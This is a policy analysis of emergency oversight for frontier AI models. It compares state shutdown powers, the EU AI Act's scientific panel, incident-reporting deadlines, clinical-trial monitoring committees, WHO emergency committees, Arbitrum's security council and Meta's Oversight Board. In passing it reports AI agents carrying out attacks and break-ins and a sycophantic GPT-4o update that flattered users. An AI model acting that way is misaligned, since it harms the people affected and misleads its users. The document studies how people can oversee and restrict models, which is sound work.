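### The case against a state power

There are good arguments against giving this power to a single state. A California shutdown order would affect hospitals and businesses around the world that have no vote there. New York or Illinois could create similar powers, and the most risk-averse state could then decide for everyone. Some technology companies made a related argument against SB 53, saying that AI should be regulated at the federal level.

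Officials can also misuse emergency powers or make mistakes with them. The federal government has its own testing centre, yet there is still real doubt about whether its Fable order was necessary. California would have to build much of its expertise from scratch. Wiblin, who supports the plan and wants it to go further, acknowledges that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every major developer in depth, and that the state agencies will need time and money to hire people.

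Courts might also reject the shutdown power. Wiblin expects companies to claim that it violates free speech, regulates conduct outside California or deprives them of due process. The due process claim applies most directly, because the state would be taking away a company's product before hearing its side. Access to an injunction and the rule that officials must use the least restrictive measure would both help California's defence.

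These objections count more against a broad power than a narrow one. If officials could act only when a catastrophe was imminent and the developer was not containing it, they should rarely need to use the power, and a state might reasonably want it while Congress has nothing in place. But somebody has to judge whether the developer is doing enough. A company that had restricted its model to approved customers would say it had contained the danger, while a cautious official might say that only a full withdrawal was enough.

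In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required a kill switch and outside safety audits. But by September 2026, after a series of attacks by AI agents, he was asking for recommendations on both, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, if passed, would override parts of California's system but perhaps not its shutdown power. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, states could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. Emergency shutdowns are not on that list, and the clause that makes section 8 the exclusive route applies only to federal officials. California might therefore keep the power to order a shutdown but lose the state reports and verifiers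 it would use to decide when to order one. However, a court might find that a state order conflicted with the federal scheme.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act gives outside experts a formal role in warning of risks. Article 68 of the act, as adopted in 2024, provides for a scientific panel to support enforcement of its rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission selects the panel's members for their expertise, and they must be independent of AI developers. A 2025 implementing regulation governs how the panel works.

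Article 90 lets the panel send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The panel can do so when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable EU-wide risk, or that it meets the conditions for the act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact at the developer. The panel sends the alert as a body, so a member worried about a model has to convince colleagues first.

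An alert lets the Commission use its powers to assess the matter once it has informed the board that represents the member states. It can demand documents from the developer under Article 91 and evaluate the model under Article 92, with access to its source code if necessary. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs for its own work.

Article 93 then lets the Commission ask the developer to comply with its ordinary duties under the act, to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that does not comply with a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may hold talks with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers binding.

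Like an IVO under the American bill, the panel can start an official process but cannot control the result. The Commission does not have to restrict a model because of an alert, and Article 90 sets no deadline for deciding. The panel's position is better in some ways, since its members do not work for the developer and can raise concerns about any company's model. But an IVO would know far more about the one developer it assesses and would have to speak within a fixed time, while the panel can choose whether to send an alert.

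The European procedure seems better suited to a danger that develops over weeks. A group of experts must agree on a reasoned alert, and an official body must examine it. The procedure has no equivalent of the American provisional order, which has its own low threshold and a fixed expiry date. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models date only from August 2026, too late for the Fable dispute.

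### How soon developers must report

Officials and experts cannot use these powers until they hear of an incident. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI set quite different deadlines for reporting incidents, and the two American proposals would add shorter ones.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
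| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed, due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's recommendations | Not law | 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk |
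| US FRONTIER Act | Bill | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

How a law defines an incident may matter more than how many hours it allows for reporting one. California's recommendations would cover any loss of control, even if it hurt nobody. In Europe, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, and it has not said whether it told the AI Office about the break-in at the Australian health portal. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* attributes this partly to uncertainty about what the law requires.

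A report to a regulator may also do nothing to help the victim. OpenAI had documented the Australian breach by 12 August. If the breach counted as a loss of control, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report by about 15 August, almost four weeks before OpenAI told Australia. But that report would have gone to the US Commerce Department, and the bill would not have required anyone to pass it on to Australia.

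### China and Amodei's proposals

China treats AI incidents as part of its general system for national emergencies. Its national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, lists AI security among the risks that officials should monitor. China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set much shorter deadlines than the American ones. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious incident, and most other network operators have four. The rules could cover a cyberattack by an AI agent, though they were not designed for frontier models. Officials lead the response, and Zhang and colleagues propose using pre-vetted experts, which would give outsiders a more definite role.

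Dario Amodei proposed American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the leading companies. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Most of the measures in Amodei's plan would apply before the public had access to a model. The evaluators would be the most useful part of the plan in a deployment incident. The plan would give the government the power to block training, but the evaluators would still need to contact somebody with authority over deployed models.

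## What happens when an emergency body can only advise?

The EU's scientific panel can raise an alarm about an AI model, but officials decide how to respond. Similarly, in clinical trials and international public health, outside experts have long advised while others made the decisions. The experts often have a lot of influence, though some of the reasons would be hard to reproduce at an AI company.

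### What a data monitoring committee sees

In many clinical trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the new treatment. The sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) does not see how the groups compare until the end. This blinding stops people from running the trial in a way that favours the result they hope for. But somebody has to check during the trial whether the treatment is killing patients.

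During a clinical trial, a data monitoring committee is often the only body that can see safety and effectiveness results for each treatment group, according to the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US drug regulator. Ethics committees generally see only figures that combine the groups. The idea of a data monitoring committee dates from 1967, when advisers to the US National Heart Institute recognised that people closely involved in a trial could not be fully objective about its early results.

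The committee's meetings usually have two parts. In the open session, members can discuss recruitment, dropouts and data quality with the sponsor. In the closed session, they see how the groups compare, and only the statistician who prepared the analysis joins them. They then usually recommend continuing the trial, but they can also recommend stopping it, suspending enrolment until they have resolved a doubt, or making a smaller change such as lowering the dose. They give the sponsor only the data it needs to decide, so that the sponsor stays largely blinded if the trial continues.

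The FDA wants every data monitoring committee to have a written charter that states the questions it must answer, the recommendations it may make, how many members must attend, how it handles conflicts of interest, and when it can hold an unscheduled meeting. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, which issues advice on running trials, recommends in *Data Monitoring Committees* that the sponsor and the committee agree on the charter before any patient enrols. Many sponsors have treated the charter as paperwork. Advarra, a company that works with sponsors, urges them in *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026) to update their charters before a difficult decision comes up.

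Under the charter, committee members who have seen the results should not redesign the trial, because they could choose changes that favour one outcome. The sponsor can propose changes, but it has not seen the results.

### Why committees fix their stopping rules beforehand

A committee that checks the results repeatedly is more likely to be misled by chance. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if a difference that large would appear less than 5% of the time when the treatment has no effect. This threshold works for a single test, but a committee that tested five times at evenly spaced points and stopped at the first significant result would have about a 14% chance of finding a difference that did not exist. The chance would be 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) if each test used only new patients, but it is lower because each test includes all the earlier patients.

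Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary is strictest at the start, when there is little data and the results are least stable. With five looks, the difference at look number *k* must exceed about 2.04 × √(5/*k*) standard errors. A standard error measures how much the result typically varies by chance. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* compares this boundary with the Pocock and Peto boundaries. The percentages in the table show how unlikely a result must be, if the treatment has no effect, before the committee considers stopping.

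| Look | Data collected | O'Brien-Fleming, standard errors | O'Brien-Fleming | Pocock | Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.84% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% | 1.6% | 5% |

At the first look, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary requires a result that chance would produce about once in 200,000 trials. By the last look, the threshold is close to the ordinary 5%. The Pocock boundary makes it easier to stop early but harder to reach a positive result at the end.

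This protection may require only a slightly larger trial. The plan for a French trial of kidney treatment in intensive care, *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, sets thresholds of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37% for analyses after 90, 180 and 270 deaths. Adding the first two analyses raised the number of patients needed from 546 to 560.

The committee has to set the rule before it sees any results, because otherwise it could choose a threshold that the results happened to pass. But it does not always need a fixed timetable for checking them. In a trial of stroke patients, *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART)*, the committee's principle was that stopping might require a difference of at least three standard errors. With a threshold this high, the exact number of checks matters little. Such a rule would suit an AI company better than a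 schedule of five checks, because no one knows in advance when an incident will happen.

Committees usually need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, because continuing a harmful treatment injures more patients, while stopping a good one too early delays its approval. The FDA makes an exception when the treatment also seems to be working, because the committee may then need a more precise estimate of the harm to weigh it against the benefit. An AI body's charter could similarly require less evidence to recommend a temporary restriction than to recommend lifting one.

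### When the sponsor disagrees

The sponsor makes the final decision on whether to stop a trial, but FDA rules make it hard to hide a safety warning. The sponsor must investigate whether it has to report the harmful events behind the committee's recommendation. If it concludes that the drug may reasonably have caused an increase in serious, unexpected events, it must tell the FDA. The FDA also encourages sponsors to pass on every safety recommendation, including those about milder side effects, and can ask for the committee's records after the trial.

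Some trials also require the sponsor to explain why it did not follow advice. *Comparing the efficacy of a web-assisted calprotectin-based treatment algorithm (IBD-live)* describes a trial for teenagers with inflammatory bowel disease. If the sponsor does not follow all of the committee's advice, it must send the advice to the ethics committee with its reasons.

A bowel cancer trial, *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, has a similar rule and adds fixed triggers. Under its plan, the trial ends after the first interim analysis if fewer than half the patients in the experimental group complete their surgery, or if that group's rate of major complications is at least 20% higher than the other group's. An AI company could combine advisers with a few automatic limits in the same way, and leave the advisers to handle anything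 the limits don't cover.

There is little evidence on how often trial sponsors follow the advice of data monitoring committees. *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* examined 586 trials that reported interim analyses. Of these, 444 continued as planned, 53 stopped early for benefit, 22 stopped for harm and 28 stopped because they were unlikely to succeed. A trial may have continued because its committee was satisfied or because its sponsor overruled a worried committee, and these figures don't distinguish between the two. Disputes may also stay private because committee discussions are confidential.

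Sponsors can have more access to data during a trial than the FDA would like. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* covers the documents for 42 trials. The sponsor could review data during the study in 8 trials and could not in 14, and the documents were unclear for the remaining 20. In 23 of the 42 trials, the sponsor could stop the trial early for any reason. A committee has less influence over a sponsor that can see the data for itself and interpret it differently.

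### The World Health Organization's Emergency Committees

A much better documented disagreement between advisers and a decision-maker comes from public health. The International Health Regulations, a set of rules on the spread of disease that covers 196 countries, let the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The term means an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response.

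The Director-General convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts, who advise on whether an outbreak meets this definition and what countries should do about it. Their advice is one of five things the Director-General must consider, along with the information from countries, the legal criteria, the scientific evidence and the risk to health, travel and trade. Even after a declaration, WHO itself can only make recommendations to governments.

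The committee and the Director-General usually agree. In June 2025, for example, the committee unanimously advised that an mpox outbreak was still an emergency, and the Director-General agreed, according to WHO's *Fourth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2025).

### Two divided committees

The committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 January 2020 but could not agree, and that day it advised against declaring an emergency. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called it back the next day, after China announced measures to contain the virus in Wuhan. China had by then confirmed 557 cases, including 17 deaths. Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020) quotes the committee's chair, Didier Houssin, as saying that half the members wanted a declaration.

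Tedros did not declare an emergency until 30 January, after the committee had met again. The week's delay was partly because the committee could only advise for or against a declaration. Several members thought it was too early for one because of its "restrictive and binary nature", and the committee asked for an intermediate level of alert (WHO, 2020). Experts who face such a choice may advise against a declaration while the evidence is weak, even if they are already worried. An AI body would have the same problem if it could only recommend shutting a model down or leaving it alone.

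In July 2022 Tedros declared mpox, then called monkeypox, an emergency without the committee's agreement. A month earlier, the committee had advised against a declaration, with 11 members opposed and three in favour. By its second meeting, on 21 July, reported cases had risen from about 3,000 to more than 14,000, but nine members were still opposed and six were in favour. Tedros declared the emergency two days later. At the press conference he described himself as a "tie-breaker" (WHO, 2022), although most members had opposed the declaration.

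The committee's report, which WHO (2022) released the same day, gives the arguments on both sides. Supporters of a declaration said the outbreak met all three legal criteria and was spreading in ways nobody fully understood. Opponents thought the disease was mostly mild and said health services could still stop it with measures aimed at men who have sex with men, the group most affected. They also feared that a declaration would increase stigma against these men, especially in countries where homosexuality is a crime.

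WHO denied that Tedros had gone against his advisers, arguing that the committee had given no advice because it had reached no consensus. Science magazine had first reported that Tedros "rejected" the advice, but changed its headline, according to a clarification in Kupferschmidt's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency*. WHO's explanation is consistent with its rules, since the members' positions were not a formal vote. But if a split committee gives no advice, the decision-maker can ignore a majority without admitting it. An AI body's charter should therefore specify what counts as its advice when members disagree.

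Clare Wenham, who studies how WHO declares emergencies, also criticized the decision. She told Kupferschmidt that the committee's failure to agree, when the outbreak clearly met the legal criteria, showed how inconsistently the process worked. She argued that governments would respond to a declaration only if they trusted that the process was the same each time.

### Acting first and asking afterwards

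On 17 May 2026, WHO Director-General Tedros declared an emergency over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda without waiting for a committee. He said no Director-General had done this before (WHO, 2026). He had consulted both countries' health ministers and was worried about how fast the disease was spreading. By 19 May, the authorities had reported more than 500 suspected cases and 130 suspected deaths, according to allAfrica's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures*.

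The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the declaration, as allAfrica's *Emergency Committee Recommendations Regarding the Epidemic of Ebola Virus* (2026) reports. Three days later Tedros issued recommendations that took its advice into account. Consulting the committee after the declaration suits a fast emergency, because the experts can check the decision and shape what follows without delaying the first response. But it also puts pressure on them to agree, since contradicting a public declaration would be awkward.

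Under the *International Health Regulations (2005)*, as amended in 2024, WHO's recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. When the Ebola committee met again in August, WHO marked each updated recommendation as new, modified or extended, so readers can easily see which measures have survived a review (allAfrica, *Second Meeting of the Ihr Emergency Committee On the Epidemic of Ebola*, 2026). Three months would be far too long for restrictions on an AI model, but a developer could use the same method with a limit of a few days.

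The amended regulations took effect in September 2025 and added a "pandemic emergency" as the highest level of alert. This does not solve the problem that the coronavirus committee described in January 2020, because the committee wanted a level below the existing declaration and the new one is above it. South Centre (2025) explains that the United States and a few other countries rejected the amendments mostly over national sovereignty, and it considers the rejections misguided.

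### Why people listen to the advisers

A data monitoring committee gets much of its influence from exclusive access to the data. A blinded sponsor cannot easily argue with a recommendation to stop, because it has not seen the comparison behind it. WHO's committees have no such advantage, because WHO's staff and the affected countries present the data to them. In July 2022 the committee had only moderate confidence in much of that data. Tedros had access to the same information as his advisers, which made it easier for him to reach a different conclusion.

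WHO's committees depend more on publication. Their reports come out within days, so journalists and governments can compare the advice with the decision. The first question at the July 2022 press conference was why Tedros had declared an emergency that his committee had not recommended. Data monitoring committees work in private during a trial, though their role may become public later. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, recommends that researchers explain their interim analyses and stopping rules.

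Decision-makers in both systems also face consequences for ignoring their advisers. A sponsor may have to justify itself to an ethics committee or the FDA, and patients could be injured in a trial that its own experts wanted to stop. A Director-General who ignores a committee has to answer to governments and the press. Because the roles of both kinds of committee were known in advance, the decision-maker cannot easily dismiss an unwelcome recommendation as interference.

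### What a frontier developer could copy

A charter would be the easiest part to copy. A frontier developer could also promise to publish its advisers' recommendations and its own response within a few days, with sensitive security details removed. Charnock and colleagues have proposed something similar for outside evaluators. If the developer rejected the advice, it could send its reasons to a regulator, much as a trial sponsor sends them to an ethics committee. The developer would still be free to reject the advice, but it would have to defend its decision while people still cared about the incident.

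Giving the advisers exclusive access to data would be much harder to arrange. A developer needs its own logs to run its service, so it cannot stop looking at them during an emergency. Its engineers will nearly always know more than the advisers, which is the reverse of a clinical trial.

The closest equivalent would be a gradual release, in which some users get a new model and others keep the old one. An independent statistician could compare complaints or dangerous answers between the groups and recommend a halt if the difference passed a limit set beforehand. Companies already run similar A/B tests, and there too, checking the results repeatedly makes false positives more likely. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports simulations in which checking four times without correction raised the false positive rate from 5% to more than 11%. Correcting for the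 repeated checks with the O'Brien-Fleming boundary kept the rate close to its target.

But a statistical rule works only if the test measures the right thing. Catching the sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update required judgement, because users in the A/B test seemed to like the update and a stricter threshold would not have revealed the problem.

### Where the comparison fails

Most AI incidents have no control group. Once a developer has given everyone the same model, it can compare events only with the period before the release, when users and attackers may have been behaving differently. Investigators can establish the cause of some incidents without a control group. The FDA notes that a single case of certain rare disorders can be enough to suggest that a drug caused it, and logs of an AI agent breaking into a server are similar evidence. It is harder to determine what the model will do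 next, and a stopping boundary can't be used to predict that.

Another comparison is sometimes possible. Anthropic, for example, checked whether weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. To run a test like this quickly, an advisory body would need to know beforehand which models to compare and what difference would justify a restriction.

AI incidents also rarely produce a steady flow of data. A trial committee can wait for the next batch of results, and the FDA doubts that a committee is worth having for very short trials. Where outside oversight of such a trial is still critical, it suggests pausing before each dose increase or using one or more independent monitors instead of a committee. Both ideas would work for AI. A developer could pause before giving a model more users or more powerful tools, and have an outside expert on call for the first hours of an incident.

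A model already in use is more like a drug on the market than a drug in a trial. *A joint industry‐sponsored data monitoring committee model* describes a committee that oversaw a safety study of drugs already on sale. Worrying results would usually lead a committee to recommend stopping a study to protect patients, but here they could be a reason to continue, because doctors and patients needed to know more about drugs they were already using. The committee could recommend reporting to the FDA sooner than planned, but stopping the study would not have taken the drugs off the market. Similarly, an AI body that could only stop a developer's tests could not take a model out of use.

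WHO's committees are therefore the better model for most AI incidents, since they work with incomplete data and no control group, and someone will object to whatever is decided. The Ebola sequence would be the most useful to copy. A developer could restrict a model on its own authority, then convene its advisers within two days to say whether the restriction should continue. However, Tedros had no product to protect, and he was willing to act before his advisers met. A developer may be reluctant to restrict its model, and if its advisers could meet only when the company called them, they might never hear about the incident. A data monitoring committee avoids this problem by meeting on a schedule and seeing the data whether or not the sponsor is worried.

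## How do outside bodies with binding emergency powers work?

Unlike data monitoring committees and WHO Emergency Committees, some newer bodies can overrule the people they advise. The security councils of certain blockchains can change a system's software directly, without asking the people who run it. Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to restore or remove a post, and Meta has agreed to comply.

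### Nine signatures out of twelve

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many independent computers keep jointly, so that no single company can rewrite it. On Arbitrum, a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, changes normally need a vote by holders of its ARB token, who together form a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). Under *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*, a change to the core software takes at least 42 days from the first poll to execution. About 18 of those days come after the vote, to give users who object time to withdraw their money.

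In an emergency, Arbitrum's Security Council can make changes without the usual vote or waiting period. Each of its 12 members holds a digital key, a secret code for signing instructions. The software that controls Arbitrum carries out an emergency instruction as soon as nine members have signed it, without a manager's approval. This arrangement is called a multi-signature wallet.

The constitution allows this only in a "true security emergency", such as a critical vulnerability that could seriously compromise the network. Afterwards the council must publish a full report on what it did and why. Nine members can also approve routine changes, but these still go through the 18-day wait. Token holders elect half the council each year and can vote to reduce its powers or abolish it. No organisation should have more than three members on the council, because four could block any action.

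Members also have duties between emergencies. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Members*, they should be reachable, take part in security drills and keep their signing key on a device they use for nothing else. The council should also be spread across time zones. An AI body would need similar arrangements for incidents at night or at weekends.

### The freeze of April 2026

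Over a weekend in April 2026, an attacker stole about $292 million from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency project. About $71 million of it was in an account on Arbitrum, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). At 11:26 on Monday night, New York time, Arbitrum's Security Council moved that money out of the attacker's reach. The council's notice dates the freeze 21 April, but The Block had reported it by 12:26 that morning, so it must have happened on the 20th.

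Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains the method. Arbitrum's contributors prepared a temporary change to the software that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum. The council used this change to send a transaction that appeared to come from the attacker and moved the money to a frozen address. It then restored the original software in the same action. The council's members had checked the contributors' work before signing, and they left the release of the money to a later decision by Arbitrum's governance.

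The council therefore acted between one and three days after the theft. Council member Griff Green wrote of "countless hours of debates" on technical, ethical and political questions, in a post that index.vn reproduced. Steven Goldfeder, a co-founder of the company that develops Arbitrum, told Parameter that "the default was do nothing" until somebody suggested a method that would not affect other users. Within hours of the freeze, the attacker began trying to move the rest of the stolen money, so the freeze might have come too late if the debate had lasted much longer.

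### Did the freeze betray decentralisation?

People use blockchains partly because nobody else is supposed to be able to move their money. NewsBTC described the freeze as a governance body overriding the normal finality of funds on a blockchain. Several users on Arbitrum's forum approved of the result but were uneasy about the council's power. Robby Greenfield pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address in the same way, for any purpose. Others asked who could request such an action and what criteria the council applied. The council had received information from law enforcement about the attacker's identity, and one user wondered whether the authorities had asked for the freeze.

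These critics have a good case about scope. The constitution's example of an emergency is a vulnerability that threatens one of the DAO's own networks, but Greenfield traced the theft to a bridge, a piece of software for moving assets between blockchains. The council was recovering stolen property rather than repairing Arbitrum. The constitution introduces its example with "such as", which leaves room for this recovery but also for many other actions.

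However, Greenfield also described Aave, a lending platform caught up in the same incident. Its governance process was too slow to adjust its risk settings, and about $8 billion was exposed. Without an emergency power, users can lose money even when everybody follows the rules. Arbitrum had also published its council's powers before the freeze, so users could have known that a freeze was possible. The freeze showed them that their money was safe from the council only as long as at least four members would refuse to sign.

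The council used its power again in May. Just after midnight on Friday 22 May, British time, the Arbitrum Foundation told members about a flaw that could have let anyone stop the DAO from carrying out its most important decisions. The council blocked the attack about 66 hours later, at 18:50 on Sunday, according to the foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) notice for 24 May. The fix was ready to sign at 18:10, so collecting the signatures took only 40 minutes.

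The emergency in May was mild. No money was at risk, and an attack would have waited seven days in a queue, where the council could have stopped it. But the routine procedure would have taken 18 days, much longer than the attacker needed.

Arbitrum's council could change the system at once, yet it took more than a day to act in April and nearly three days in May. An AI body should expect similar delays unless the developer has prepared its deployment corrections beforehand. Arbitrum's council could also examine the exact change before signing it. Members of an AI body would find it harder to check what they were approving, because nobody can predict everything a new filter will do to a model's behaviour.

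### What Meta has to obey

Mark Zuckerberg announced the Oversight Board in 2018, when Facebook's reputation was suffering from the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and accusations that its carelessness had contributed to the massacre of the Rohingya in Myanmar. The Board has about 20 members from around the world. They judge posts against Meta's rules and international human rights law.

Meta's Oversight Board can issue binding rulings on whether a particular post stays up or comes down. Meta must respond to the Board's policy recommendations but doesn't have to follow them. *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026) discusses the hardest test of a binding ruling, an order to take down a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents. Kenji Yoshino, a law professor who sits on the Board, said members had feared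 that Hun Sen would ban Facebook or shut down the country's internet. Meta disagreed with the Board about the video but obeyed, as Yoshino says it always has with such rulings.

A company can weaken a body like the Board while obeying its rulings, by giving it less money or fewer cases. The Board's money comes from a trust, which protects what Meta has already paid in, but Meta is the only contributor and decides how much to add. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years, and in May 2026 it added $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta cut the Board's funding in 2026, told members it might stop paying after 2028, and had been referring fewer cases.

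### Twelve days

The Oversight Board usually takes several months to decide a case, according to Rappler. In "exceptional circumstances", such as when a post could have urgent real-world consequences, its bylaws provide for an expedited review of up to 30 days. The Board first used this procedure on 7 December 2023, when it took up two cases about the war between Israel and Hamas. One concerned a video of an Israeli woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her, and the other a video of dead and injured Palestinians near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza.

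The Oversight Board decided both cases in 12 days, its fastest rulings. By then Meta had already restored the videos with warning screens. The Board overturned the original removals and approved the restorations, so its rulings did not change the status of either video. They came more than ten weeks after the attacks of 7 October.

The Board's findings about the company's emergency measures were more useful. After the attacks, Meta had made its automatic filters more aggressive, and they removed the hospital video and rejected the user's appeal without human review. In October, Meta began to allow hostage videos that condemned the attacks or raised awareness of them, but at first only from accounts on a list of users who get extra review. Meta did not extend this to everyone until 16 November. The Board concluded that Meta should have adapted faster. A frontier developer that tightens its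 filters in a hurry will also block legitimate users, and somebody outside the company could usefully check how many are blocked and for how long.

### From Trump's suspension to a crisis protocol

Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely on 7 January 2021, the day after the attack on the Capitol, and referred the decision to the Oversight Board two weeks later. On 5 May the Board upheld the suspension but rejected the indefinite penalty, which was not one of Facebook's normal penalties, and told the company to choose a proportionate response. In June the company changed the suspension to two years, as announced in *In Response to Oversight Board, Trump Suspended for Two Years* (Clegg, 2021).

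One of the ruling's 19 recommendations was that Meta write and publish a policy for crises in which its regular processes would not prevent imminent harm. In its reply, *Case on former President Trump's suspension from Facebook*, Meta promised a Crisis Policy Protocol. The protocol would set the threshold for introducing special policies in a crisis and specify when to reassess and end them. Meta already had playbooks for emergencies, but an outside body got it to commit to a more formal system.

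Meta used the protocol when Trump's two-year suspension ran out, and let him return. Meta (2023) explained that it had considered the conduct of the 2022 midterm elections and experts' assessments of the security situation. The Oversight Board welcomed the protocol and asked for more details of the assessment, but noted that the decision "sat with Meta alone". Although the Board had insisted on a proper end to the suspension, it had no say in whether the conditions for ending it were met.

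This is a serious limit for anyone who wants to copy the arrangement. An outside body could make a developer write down conditions for bringing a model back online, but the developer could still be the only judge of whether it had met them.

### How far Meta follows the Board

By July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta had adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations, wholly or partly (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026, *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*).

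The percentage probably overstates how much the Board has changed what Meta does. Meta promised to implement 15 of the 19 Trump recommendations in full, but several of its answers mostly describe what it was already doing. For instance, the Board advised Meta to put safety before expression when influential users threaten harm. Meta accepted this advice but replied that it had always removed posts whose risks outweighed their public interest.

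The recommendations Meta resisted were more uncomfortable for the company. It declined to report how often its special review of prominent accounts made mistakes, saying it had no way to measure this. The Board also asked Meta to investigate whether it had contributed to the false story of election fraud that led to the violence of 6 January. Meta agreed only in part and said independent researchers and elected officials were better placed to investigate.

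The Board also depends on Meta for facts. In the Trump case, Meta told the Board that it had never used its newsworthiness exemption to leave up anything on Trump's accounts. While preparing its reply to the recommendations, the company found that it had used it for a video in 2019. An AI developer could make a similar honest mistake during an incident, when its advisers would have no time to wait for a correction.

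Some of Meta's most important choices never reach the Board as binding cases. Zuckerberg ended the company's US fact-checking programme in January 2025, and the Board criticised the haste of the change in April, when it was well under way. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* reports that in October 2026 the Board used a public statement to object to Meta's mistaken action against political accounts in the United States and Brazil. The Board had also repeatedly asked for better labels on AI-generated videos. By September 2026 Meta had made few changes and had not agreed to many of these requests, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*.

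Even so, Yoshino thinks the recommendations have done more good than the binding rulings. Many of the rulings correct obvious mistakes that Meta would have fixed if anyone had looked properly, while the recommendations deal with why the mistakes happen. This may be true of social media, where the same mistake occurs thousands of times and a better policy can prevent repeats, but an emergency involving an AI model may happen only once.

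### The July 2026 proposal

Yoshino and Lemos, both members of the Board, urged frontier developers in July to create independent bodies that take specific decisions and publish their reasons. Each body would need three things:

- Independent members from many countries. The company could not take back their funding or control who joined, and members would serve fixed terms and lose their seats only for good cause.
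- Standards that the company cannot change when they become inconvenient. These could be international human rights law or commitments the company has already made.
- Published decisions, with a clear line between binding rulings and advice. The company would have to answer both in public.

They criticise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust on the last point, because its governing agreement is secret.

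Board members have some stake in the advice they give. If Meta stops funding the Board, the Board's trust could set up a new body that works for other technology platforms. Quartz (2026) reports that Board members have argued their experience would be useful to AI companies, though working for them would require changes to the Board's legal documents and perhaps Meta's consent. In October the Oversight Board addressed an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

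The proposal would work poorly for deciding whether to withdraw a model within hours, because the Board's fastest decision took 12 days. If a body that fast had taken up OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update on the day it launched, it would still have ruled a week after the old version was back. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, another of the Board's founding members concedes that a body that only reviews cases after the harm is "structurally too slow for AI", and wants it to anticipate risks as well.

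A faster timetable would not be enough. Every Board member can read or watch the post they are judging, and they mostly have to decide what it means and which rule applies. In an AI incident, they may have to use thousands of pages of logs to work out what the model will do next. Human rights law is a good guide to whether a government may silence its critics, but it can't be used to judge whether a jailbreak is dangerous. Anthropic's draft severity scale would be more useful for that.

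A wrong decision about an AI model would also do much more harm than one about a post. Meta can restore a post with little effort, and losing one rarely hurts the company. The Hun Sen ruling was unusual because Meta might have lost access to a whole country by obeying it. Withdrawing a popular model would cost its developer money every time, so Meta's perfect record on individual posts is weak evidence that a developer would obey an order to withdraw one.

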